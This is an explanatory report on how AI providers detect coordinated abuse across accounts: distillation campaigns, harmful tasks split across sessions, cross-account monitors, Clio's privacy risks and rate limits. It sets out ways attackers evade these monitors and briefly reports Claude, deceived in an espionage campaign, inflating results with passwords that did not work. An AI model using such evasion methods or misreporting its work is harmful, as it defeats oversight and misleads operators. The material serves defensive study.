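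The advisory contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. Other evidence still supports the general allegation, but the error is a reason to be careful with the lists of which model helped to train which.

When US officials raised the issue of distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts replied that it was a standard technique, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. They are right that distillation is standard. Developers use it in many countries, and it is not illegal in itself. The US objects to the scale, the fake accounts and the breach of the providers' terms.

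People also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

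The number of exchanges cannot settle the disagreement, because it measures how much a company collected, not how much its models improved. Anthropic reports that its own research achieved large gains in areas such as coding with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it has not published the experiments. Training the same model with and without the copied answers would provide better evidence. These companies could make that comparison, but none has published one.

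### Looking for a group in the queries alone

Anthropic found many of these accounts through network addresses, payments and other records. A careful attacker might leave no useful traces in those records, so Khilar asked what a provider could still learn from the questions alone. Khilar wrote down predictions before running each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that were wrong.

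The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat does not identify accounts, so Khilar treated each anonymized network address as one. Khilar developed the detectors on 24 weeks of traffic from before May 2024. The main test used 17 later weeks that had not influenced any design decision, since a detector repeatedly adjusted to fit the same weeks will usually look better on them than on new ones.

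Khilar added simulated campaigns to this traffic. In each campaign, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 questions a week, most often from a published set of math problems. Each account sent about as many questions as a typical user, so volume alone would not reveal it. The detector had to flag weeks that contained a campaign, with a target of no more than one false alarm per hundred weeks without one.

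The method resembles the similarity networks that researchers use to find coordinated accounts on social media, but it compares the subjects of people's questions rather than shared links or posting times. Software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then summarizes all the questions from each account. The detector subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks and looks for accounts that differ from it in the same way.

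Suppose, for simplicity, that users ask about only three subjects, and that in a normal month 20 percent of questions are about math, 40 percent about programming and 40 percent about cooking. Accounts A and B belong to a campaign that collects answers to math problems, but B's reseller also forwards other customers' questions through it. Account C belongs to a keen cook.

| Account | Math | Programming | Cooking | Difference from normal |
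| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | +60, −30, −30 |
| B | 50% | 25% | 25% | +30, −15, −15 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0, −30, +30 |

Each of B's three differences from normal is half of A's, so B differs in the same direction as A but only half as much. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare directions, is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two that have no direction in common. It is 1 for A and B, and 0 for C compared with either. A detector that looked for the largest differences might pick out A and miss B, while one that compares directions would group them.

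The real detector uses many more numbers and compares all the accounts at once. It finds the strongest direction that accounts share, selects the accounts that contribute most to it, and scores how closely their questions focus on a subject. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds nearly all scores from past weeks.

When Khilar set that threshold once, on early weeks, the detector raised false alarms in 12 percent of later weeks instead of 1 percent. Khilar got better results by using whole past weeks, which kept groups of ordinary users who ask similar questions intact. The textbook method of simulating normal traffic by mixing accounts from different weeks at random fails because it breaks up these groups, and the detector then treats the next one as a campaign.

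### What the detectors caught

Khilar tested three versions of the detector on the 17 new weeks. The first gives more weight to accounts that differ greatly from normal. The second considers only direction. The third also considers direction but examines up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm. When Khilar added traffic to a week, an alarm counted only if the detector raised none for the same week without the added traffic.

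| Traffic added | Size and direction | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math campaign, 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Disguised math campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless math test, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless math test, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

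All three versions of the cross-account monitor were very good at finding campaigns that didn't try to hide. Per-account monitors, which Khilar tested on the development weeks, caught almost none, because no single account was unusual enough. This is good evidence that a cross-account monitor can detect campaigns that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The first version also picked out individual accounts. On the development weeks, at least 94 percent of the accounts it picked out belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. A provider could use such a list to start an investigation, but banning every account on it would leave most of the campaign's accounts active.

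On the development weeks, the first version caught 93 percent of the campaigns that asked about math and 62 percent of those that asked about programming, but only 1 percent of those that covered a broad range of subjects. A company copying a general-purpose model might well ask about many subjects, though the campaigns Anthropic reported concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

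Disguise weakened every version of the detector, and only the one that considers direction alone remained useful. It caught 57 percent of disguised campaigns in this test and 96 percent in a variant that included more of each week's users. A slow start was a more serious problem, because the detector learns what is normal from past weeks and can come to treat a gradually growing campaign as normal. Even the direction-only version then caught 32 percent of campaigns instead of 98 percent. Khilar recommends keeping an old, fixed record of normal traffic and checking whether the current record drifts away from it.

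Harmless tests are a problem for any provider that wants to act on alarms automatically. Companies often measure a model's ability by sending it a standard set of questions, sometimes from several accounts. When Khilar simulated this with a math test sent from ten accounts, the detectors raised an alarm about as often as they did for distillation. They detect a group of accounts that has moved together toward an unusual subject, regardless of what the group will do with the answers. Tests covering a broad range of subjects caused far fewer alarms on the development weeks, but so did broad distillation campaigns.

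### From hundreds of accounts to a real service

These results come from small groups of users. In the weeks with simulated campaigns, the 50 campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts the detector examined. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05 percent. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would make up about half a percent of the accounts on a service with a million.

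When campaign accounts were 2.5 percent of the total or less, every version of the detector Khilar tested either missed too many campaigns or raised too many false alarms. As the number of users grows, more harmless groups appear, and the detector starts selecting them instead of the campaign. The campaign remained distinctive, but the detector could not find its accounts unaided. When Khilar specified which accounts to score, they scored above the threshold even when they were only 0.5 percent of 10,000 accounts.

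The version that examines up to 20 groups could find them, but only with a threshold that Khilar chose after seeing the test data, which no provider could do. With thresholds that a provider could set in advance, its best false-alarm rate was 5 percent, at which it caught between 53 and 100 percent of undisguised campaigns. Khilar estimates that on a service with 100,000 accounts, this version would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week. Reviewers could probably check that many, but banning flagged accounts automatically would be hard to justify.

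The results were much better when the provider already knew some of the campaign's accounts. Starting from 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might find through payment or network records, Khilar searched for others whose questions differed from normal in the same direction. This recovered 96 to 100 percent of the campaign in groups of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the search was given the campaign's size. Even so, analyzing queries seems more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one.

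### The limit that ordinary users set

Harmless groups can also send coordinated queries. Students in a class may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. If a campaign behaves exactly like one of these groups, any test of its queries that catches the campaign will catch the harmless group too, so a better detector would not solve all of these problems.

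Khilar turns this into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a harmless group behaving exactly like the campaign appears in a given week, and let *a* be the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm in a week without a campaign. The probability that the test detects the campaign, called its power, is at most *a*/*p*.

If *p* is 0.1, a class with the same homework appears in about 100 of 1,000 weeks without a campaign. If *a* is 0.01, the test can raise an alarm in at most ten of the 1,000 weeks. Even if all ten fall in weeks when the class appears, the test raises an alarm in only 10 percent of those weeks. The test can't distinguish a week with the campaign from a week with the class, so it can catch the campaign at most 10 percent of the time.

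The table gives the highest possible detection rate for several values.

| How often a matching harmless group appears | False alarms in 1% of weeks | False alarms in 5% of weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of weeks | No limit | No limit |
| 5% of weeks | 20% | No limit |
| 10% of weeks | 10% | 50% |
| 50% of weeks | 2% | 10% |

The provider can catch more campaigns by accepting more false alarms, but it would then wrongly flag the students more often. If the test uses only queries, more computing power or a better detector would not raise the limit. The provider would need other information that separates the two groups, such as payment records showing that the students use different cards while the campaign's accounts all use one.

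The formula applies only when the harmless group and the campaign match exactly and the rest of the week's traffic is unrelated to either. Most campaigns will differ at least slightly from every ordinary group, so the provider can collect evidence over several weeks. If the average evidence from one week is *D*, measured on a logarithmic scale, the best possible test needs about ln(1/*a*)/*D* weeks. With *a* at 0.01, that is about five weeks if *D* is 1 and 46 weeks if *D* is 0.1. An imperfect disguise therefore delays detection, and nearly a year may be long enough for a distiller to finish training a model.

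The same mathematics also limits how much a patient attacker can take. About 1.5 percent of the ordinary WildChat questions were on the kind of math that the simulated campaigns targeted. At that rate, the same number of queries from ordinary users as the campaign sent over twelve weeks would include about 290 such questions. Khilar calculates that the attacker could add only about 51 more without giving an ideal monitor enough evidence to detect the campaign. This allowance grows with the square root of the traffic, so four times as many queries would permit only twice as many extra math questions. But the calculation assumes that the monitor knows which accounts to watch, and finding those accounts was the hardest part in the experiments.

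How much ordinary users coordinate also changes over time. Khilar measured the strongest shared pattern among real accounts and compared it with the pattern that remained after shuffling their questions at random. A ratio of 1 would mean no coordination. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in later weeks of data from the same public project. A business service, where many employees of one company do similar work, might have a very different ratio. Khilar therefore recommends that providers measure the ratio on their own traffic before relying on such a detector.

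### How much a hidden campaign can learn

A campaign that avoids detection may still fail if the answers it collects teach the student model very little. Khilar trained the student, a small model with 360 million parameters, on the questions and answers that each simulated campaign would have collected. With 3,000 queries, the undisguised math campaign raised the student's test score by 10.4 points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42 percent as much. To escape detection, the attacker had to ask questions that looked like ordinary users' questions, and few of these were useful for training.

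That 42 percent comes from one small student, one test and two training runs for each campaign. The test had 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points means about 18 more correct answers. The student was trained on answers from existing datasets and logs, not from a live teacher. The attacker used a small model to imitate users' writing, and a better model might have hidden more useful questions.

How much disguising the questions weakens the training also depends on the student model. For the model that already knew the math, disguised questions worked as well as undisguised ones, as far as Khilar could measure. The companies that Anthropic named already have strong models. They may be trying to teach those models new skills, in which case disguising the questions could make the training much less effective, or to draw out abilities the models already have, in which case it could make little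 difference. Khilar's experiments cannot show which is more common.

Fast detection doesn't prevent all of the loss either, because the provider cannot take back answers that the attacker has already saved. The detectors usually caught the undisguised campaign in its first week, but by the end of that week it had collected enough answers to raise the small model's score by an estimated 8.8 points, more than half of the gain from 10,000 queries.

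### Why relays are the hardest case

A relay forwards questions written by real users, so it does not have to invent realistic ones. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, each account sent a few ordinary questions on whatever subjects the customers chose. If this traffic is statistically identical to that of Claude's own customers, no test based only on queries can tell the two apart.

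A provider may still be able to detect the relay. If it puts several customers' conversations through one account, that account might switch between languages, writing styles and unrelated projects more often than one person would. If it forwards only the hardest requests, its accounts will show an unusually high share of difficult ones. Khilar suggests both possibilities but did not simulate a relay, and calls simulating one the most important experiment still to do.

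Alibaba's campaign was the opposite. Khilar notes that its accounts all used one fixed prompt and sent hundreds of requests a day, so a provider could find them with a simple text match or volume check. The study's most sophisticated detectors are designed for campaigns between these two, but none of the cases that Anthropic describes in detail clearly falls there. Such campaigns may be rare, or providers may not have caught them yet.

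Evidence from outside the conversations is likely to matter more for relays. A relay needs thousands of accounts, payment methods and network connections, and it has to advertise. Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole network of accounts to the organization behind it instead of banning the accounts one by one, and may require identity checks when it sees signs of resale. But an account opened with stolen credentials has the name and payment history of a real customer, so linking it to the relay may depend on noticing a sudden change in the customer's behavior.

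## Harmful tasks split across accounts, and a monitor that reads across them

A distillation campaign sends a model many requests of the same kind. An attacker can also split one harmful task into parts that have little in common, each of which looks like ordinary work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group doing this with Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

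The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. Their software gave separate instances of Claude narrow technical tasks without stating the overall purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at a peak rate of several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

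Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) that Anthropic recognized the campaign by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic is less specific, attributing the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as they found them. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts. The case is good evidence that attackers split work across sessions, but it doesn't show how widely they spread it across accounts.

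### Keeping a record of each user

In a 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task. The 50 multiple-choice biology questions were too hard for weak models without safeguards, and safety-trained models usually refused them. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly when asked directly, and the best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 19 percent. When a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking ones and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 45 to 51 percent right. Newer OpenAI models may respond differently.

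Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found a smaller effect in tests of nine models on two harmful tasks. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time when one prompt contained the whole task, 26 percent when the parts came one after another in one conversation, and 37 percent when each part had its own session. Splitting the task made little difference for some models, including GPT-5.4.

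The per-user detector in the 2025 benchmark recovered some of the missing context by showing a language model up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests. The model ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 71 percent of the time when it saw single requests, and ranked a harmful user above a harmless one 86 percent of the time when it saw the stored requests. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless requests. Brown and colleagues argued that switching accounts to escape the detector takes money and effort and may itself look suspicious, but they did not test this.

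Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests sounded. Experts first list the components of an attack, such as the fake login page and the email that a phishing scam needs. After each session, a language model marks which components the answers supplied, and these marks stay on the user's record. Magnet flags the user once the record contains enough components of any one attack. In 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75 percent of attacks, while a monitor that judged each session alone caught 45 percent. For both monitors, about 95 percent of the flags were correct.

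Isak and Dressman assumed that attackers stay on one account. Pooling everybody's records would not solve the problem, because the pooled record would soon contain every component of an attack. Suppose an attack has four components, and 1 percent of ordinary users obtain each one for innocent reasons, independently of the others. A particular user has a one in 100 million chance of having all four, but the pooled record of 1,000 users would almost certainly contain them all. A cross-account monitor therefore has to identify which accounts might belong together before it combines their evidence.

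### Clio

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for such groups by sorting conversations by content. A language model summarizes each conversation, and other software turns the summary into a vector, a list of numbers like the ones Khilar used to compare questions. Clio then clusters conversations with similar vectors, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Analysts can browse the clusters without knowing in advance what they are looking for. The researchers estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

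Clio helped Anthropic find several groups of accounts that were abusing Claude. One group was generating search-engine keywords about a single topic, and none of its conversations broke Anthropic's rules when read alone. Accounts in another group shared a complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for one violation of its rule against such role-play, but it banned these accounts because they were coordinated. A third group was reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these cases.

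Authorized employees investigated the accounts before Anthropic banned them, and Tamkin and colleagues write that the company does not ban anyone because of a cluster alone. They don't report how many campaigns Clio missed, but they warn that Clio cannot find rare behavior, even when it is very harmful, so a small espionage campaign might never form a noticeable cluster. Clio also analyzes conversations after they happen, so the attackers may already have what they wanted by then.

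### Checking other accounts before answering

Brown and colleagues built a cross-account monitor that works while users wait for an answer. When a request arrives, a small language model reads it along with the conversation so far and scores its suspiciousness from 0 to 1. A standard monitor would use only this score and refuse the request if it was too high.

The new monitor also turns the text into a vector and compares it with the center of each existing cluster of requests. A cluster can contain requests from any user. If the nearest center is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the center moves slightly toward the request's vector. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests and discards duplicates.

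Most requests get no further review. The monitor calls a second language model if the new request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if its cluster contains enough evidence from other sessions. To decide whether the evidence is enough, the monitor adds up the cluster's highest scores and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires several requests to exceed a minimum score, so that one alarming request cannot trigger a review of the whole cluster.

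Suppose the monitor adds the three highest scores and requires a total of at least 1.5, with each of the three at 0.4 or more. Every request in the table comes from a different account.

| Cluster | Scores | Three highest added | Does the second model review it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of one attack | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Ordinary programming | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
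| Security students doing the same exercise | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.7 | Yes |

A standard monitor that refused only requests scoring above 0.8 would allow all twelve. The cross-account monitor would send two of the clusters to the second model, which would have to tell the attackers from the students. The second model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious ones in its cluster and decides whether to allow or refuse it. Under its instructions, similar evidence from separate sessions counts for more than repetition within one session.

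Clustering reduces computation because the monitor compares each request with a limited number of cluster centers. If 27,000 stored conversations form 500 clusters, placing a new request takes 500 comparisons, whereas comparing it with every stored conversation would take 27,000. Comparing every pair of stored conversations would take about 364 million, and the provider would have to keep updating the results as new requests arrived. The second model takes much more computation to run, but the monitor rarely calls it.

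### The test in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues first built an attack. A supervising model received hard hacking exercises and passed disguised parts of each one to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, in separate sessions. The supervisor could not solve any of the exercises alone, but with this help it solved 37 percent. In an initial comparison, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack contained in one session, but only 20 percent of those spread across several.

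For the main test, the researchers hid 50 such campaigns in traffic from coding agents and web-browsing agents, with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They ran the test five times with different harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and counted a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

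| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser setting | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, looser setting | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor caught about 33 of the 50 campaigns and the standard monitor caught 27 or 28, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one and the same false-positive rate for both monitors. The improvement is useful, but about a third of the campaigns still got through without a single refusal.

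The false alarms would be a serious problem for a large service. One test stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, and at a false-alarm rate of 1.47 percent, the monitor would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones. On a service with ten million harmless conversations a day, the same rate would interrupt 147,000. A general chatbot might have a lower rate, because most of its users don't ask about code, but a provider of coding agents could not assume that. The looser setting would interrupt about 1,170 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, compared with 2,450 for a standard monitor that caught as many campaigns.

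The looser setting also shortened the time to detection, which the researchers measured as the number of harmful steps an attacker took before a refusal. It was 25.4 steps for the cross-account monitor and 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 percent of campaigns. When a monitor missed a campaign, the researchers counted the campaign's full length, so the figure improves when a monitor catches more campaigns, even if it catches none of them sooner. An attacker may also have done considerable damage after 25 harmful steps.

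About 99 percent of requests took about as long as they did with the standard monitor, so most users would notice little extra delay. The longest waits came mainly when the monitor called the second model.

### Two months of attacks by six people

Six members of the research team then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Unlike real attackers, they could see the suspiciousness scores and which cluster each request joined.

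The researchers found two main weaknesses. Changes in wording could scatter one attack over neighboring clusters, so that no single cluster held enough evidence. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers had the monitor check several related clusters for each request, remove duplicates, and show the second model only the most suspicious examples.

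The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it was not designed to. The attackers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak, even after switching user IDs. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag their requests. A longer history within one conversation did not have the same effect beyond the first few thousand tokens. Brown and colleagues conclude that evidence from other accounts can expose both jailbreakers and people who split up tasks.

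This result is probably more relevant to forum users than the hacking test. People who copy a jailbreak from a forum also send variants of one prompt from many accounts, and a cluster of those variants could give a company the examples it needs for rapid response. But the test involved six people using many IDs, not hundreds of strangers. The researchers reported that the monitor caught 82 percent of sessions in which attackers tried to deceive the second model with fake approvals, but they did not report an overall catch rate for the jailbreaks.

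### Similar requests with different purposes

The monitor can combine the parts of an attack only if they are in the same cluster or nearby ones. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can find requests that serve the same purpose. They mixed 2,005 parts of harmful and harmless tasks with 50,000 real chatbot queries. For each part, five models searched the collection for another part of the same task.

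The best model, which the researchers trained for this purpose, ranked a correct match first 96 percent of the time, but only 77 percent after they added similar queries from other tasks. General-purpose models, which look for similar meaning, did worse, at 69 to 73 percent. When the collection included more competing tasks, the five models found a correct match for only 51 to 62 percent of the parts of harmful tasks, compared with 88 to 96 percent for harmless ones.

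These results suggest that look-alike requests are a bigger obstacle than the volume of unrelated traffic. Brown and colleagues' monitor clusters requests with a general-purpose model, so it may have the same difficulty, although Liao and colleagues did not test that model. A real service has many security engineers whose work resembles parts of an attack. Their requests could fill a cluster with misleading evidence, while the real parts of the attack end up in other clusters.

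### What the simulation leaves out

Even with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the simulated traffic probably contained a far higher share of attack conversations than a real service would. Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Khilar's detectors, which used only the topics of people's questions, had a similar problem with large numbers of users. Suspiciousness scores should help, because a class asking about ordinary homework would form a cluster but not trigger a review.

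A class in computer security might still trigger the monitor. As a safe substitute for real attacks, the test used capture-the-flag exercises, in which people practice hacking on systems set up for the purpose. The researchers told the monitor to treat these exercises as forbidden, though they don't argue that providers should refuse them. Under this policy, students working on the same exercise would count as attackers. The results therefore don't show how well the monitor can separate an attack from legitimate security work that looks the same, which is the distinction a provider would most need to make.

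The attacker was also simulated by software, which sent every part of the task to models watched by one monitor. A real group could divide the parts among several companies, none of which would see the whole task. It might also have less need for a commercial model. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90 percent of the exercises alone and did no better when it passed disguised parts to GPT-5.2. An attacker who could run such a model privately would have little reason to risk detection by sending parts of these exercises to a monitored model, although harder tasks might still require outside help.

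Refusing one request does not stop a campaign. The attackers can reword the request or try it from another account, while accounts the monitor has not flagged keep working. In the espionage case, Anthropic needed ten days of investigation to map the operation. A real-time monitor could trigger such an investigation sooner, but Brown and colleagues did not test what happens after an alarm.

### Privacy

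A cross-account monitor uses some people's conversations to judge others. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores suspicious transcripts and shows them to the second model when a stranger's request joins the same cluster. The provider could therefore refuse to answer a harmless user partly because of what strangers wrote, and could not fully explain the refusal without revealing the strangers' conversations. Brown and colleagues do not discuss privacy. Liao and colleagues warn that combining unrelated queries can make harmless users look dangerous.

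The provider also has to keep conversations long enough to connect the parts of an attack, which a patient attacker can spread over months. Some business customers have agreements that prevent Anthropic from retaining their data, and Clio does not analyze their conversations. This protects those customers, but Clio would miss an attacker who had stolen one of their API keys.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, a model leaves private details out of its summaries, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster description that still contains private information. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic could not otherwise identify and ban the people responsible.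 Only a small number of authorized employees can see these results.

Clio can leak private information even with its protections on. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a copy of Clio, using real chatbot conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The simulated attacker was an outsider who could add conversations to the system and read its published summaries. In a collection of 1,000 conversations analyzed by Claude models, the attacker identified the target's illness in 39 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for guessing from the target's age, gender and one symptom.

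A more cautious attacker, who knew five symptoms and named an illness only when a summary revealed it, was always right with the Claude models. The attack worked less often as the collection grew, succeeding on 26 percent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent (two of 100 invented patients) among 100,000. Clio often analyzes much larger collections, so the average user's risk from this attack is probably small, though it could still harm a person whose illness it reveals.

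In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that an outside audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover an attacker who could both plant conversations and read the results. They did not attack the live system, where planting enough conversations would be harder. But people who already run thousands of accounts might manage it, and a Sybil attack would then threaten other users' privacy as well as the model.

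This attack depends on published summaries, so it does not directly apply to safety investigations, whose detailed results stay inside the company. The main risks there are that employees misuse their access or draw the wrong conclusion from a cluster. A provider could reduce the first risk by storing less. Magnet's record for each user needs only a list of components marked yes or no, which reveals much less than full transcripts. But a note that someone has obtained parts of a weapon is still sensitive, and a reviewer could not verify it without the transcript.

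## Rate limits, identity checks and bans compared with detection

A provider can make coordinated attacks harder without reading anyone's conversations by limiting how much each account does, checking who opens accounts, and banning accounts that break its rules. How well these measures work against a group depends mostly on how easily the group can get new accounts.

### How a rate limit works

Many services enforce rate limits with a token bucket. A token here is permission to make one request, unrelated to the tokens of text that models process. Each account has a bucket that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Every request uses one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty.

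Suppose a bucket holds up to ten tokens and gains one every six seconds, and each request uses one. A user who has been away can send ten requests at once, but an eleventh sent immediately will fail. Thirty seconds later the bucket has five tokens, so the user can send five more requests. Over an hour the user can send at most 610, using the ten tokens there at the start and the 600 that arrive. A simpler counter that allows ten requests a minute and resets on the minute is easier to exploit, because a user could send ten requests just before the reset and ten just after, for a total of 20 within a couple of seconds.

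Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company uses a token bucket for its API and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second. Separate limits apply to input and output text and to monthly spending. A customer on the lowest standard tier can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day, nearly twice what Alibaba's whole distillation campaign sent at its peak. The spending limit on that tier, $500 a month, is much tighter. If an exchange cost five cents, that would cover only 10,000 exchanges.

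Anthropic may start new customers below its standard rate limits while they build up a history, which it describes as a measure against fraud. It also limits how fast a customer's usage can grow. Both rules make a new account less useful to an attacker than an old one. They also make old accounts more attractive to thieves, because a stolen API key comes with its owner's higher limits. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, had stolen AI keys in several break-ins. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

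### What to attach the limit to

A rate limit on each account is the simplest, but a person can open several accounts. A limit on each payment card is stricter, though Alibaba's accounts used virtual cards, which are easy to create in large numbers. A limit on each device catches someone who switches between accounts on one phone, but it also affects people who share a computer at home or in a library.

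IP addresses are a poor stand-in for people. A university or mobile network may put thousands of users behind a few addresses, so a strict limit per address would lock many of them out. An attacker can also rent residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home connections. Alibaba's accounts also used residential proxies.

Anthropic sets its API limits per organization, so a company cannot increase its allowance by giving each employee a separate key. An attacker who wants a larger allowance has to invent organizations. Anthropic found many throwaway organizations behind a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to write messages.

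### What a limit costs a group

Suppose a group wants to make *Q* requests in *T* days, and each account is limited to *r* requests per day. One account can make *rT* requests in that time, so the group needs *Q*/(*rT*) accounts. If each account costs *c*, the group pays *cQ*/(*rT*) for accounts. Halving the limit or doubling the price of an account doubles this cost.

At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through about 3,500 accounts, or about 857 each. With a daily limit of 100 requests per account, the same volume would have required nearly 30,000 accounts.

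An account that the provider bans after *L* days delivers only *rL* requests, so the group needs *Q*/(*rL*) accounts in total. Closing accounts in half the time therefore doubles the number the group needs, just as halving the rate limit would, but it doesn't restrict ordinary customers as long as the provider rarely closes their accounts by mistake. The table shows how many accounts a group would need to send 90 million requests in 30 days, which is Alibaba's peak rate kept up for a month.

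| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed if none are banned | Accounts needed if each lasts three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 857 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

Rate limits and detection work best together because a limit forces the group to use more accounts, and each extra account gives the provider another chance to detect the group. In earlier research that Khilar cites, attackers who adapted to a detector that monitored individual accounts had to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

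A rate limit would have barely affected Moonshot's relay, which sent about six requests per account per day. With a limit of 100 a day, Moonshot could have forwarded the same traffic through 300 accounts. It used 5,380, which suggests it spread its requests to avoid notice rather than to stay under a cap. A limit low enough to affect the relay would also have stopped many ordinary customers partway through a conversation.

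A crowd of real people with one account each is just as hard to restrain this way. A thousand forum members who each try 20 jailbreaks a day make 20,000 attempts a day. In Anthropic's bounties for its newer classifiers, participants found about one serious jailbreak per 114,000 attempts. If the forum members searched equally well, they would find one in about six days on average, without anyone sending an unusual number of requests. Once one of them posted it, the others might need only a request or two each to use it.

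### The price of an account

Many online services ask new users for a phone number and text them a code. Vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes, using banks of SIM cards or virtual numbers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracked the vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification over the year to July 2025.

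| Country of the phone number | Average price |
| --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. The global average price also varies by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

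The listed price understates the real cost because some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. If both charged the US average and gave no refunds, a working verification would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, but numbers on physical SIM cards are hard to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

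Verifying 30,000 accounts would cost $7,800 at the average US price and about $148,000 at the average Japanese price. Both are small compared with the $4.5 million that 90 million exchanges would cost at five cents each, so phone verification is unlikely to deter a company that pays for its usage. It matters more to a group that pays with stolen cards or relies on free accounts. These prices cover only the text message. A group that wants paid accounts also needs payment methods and usually a way to disguise its location.

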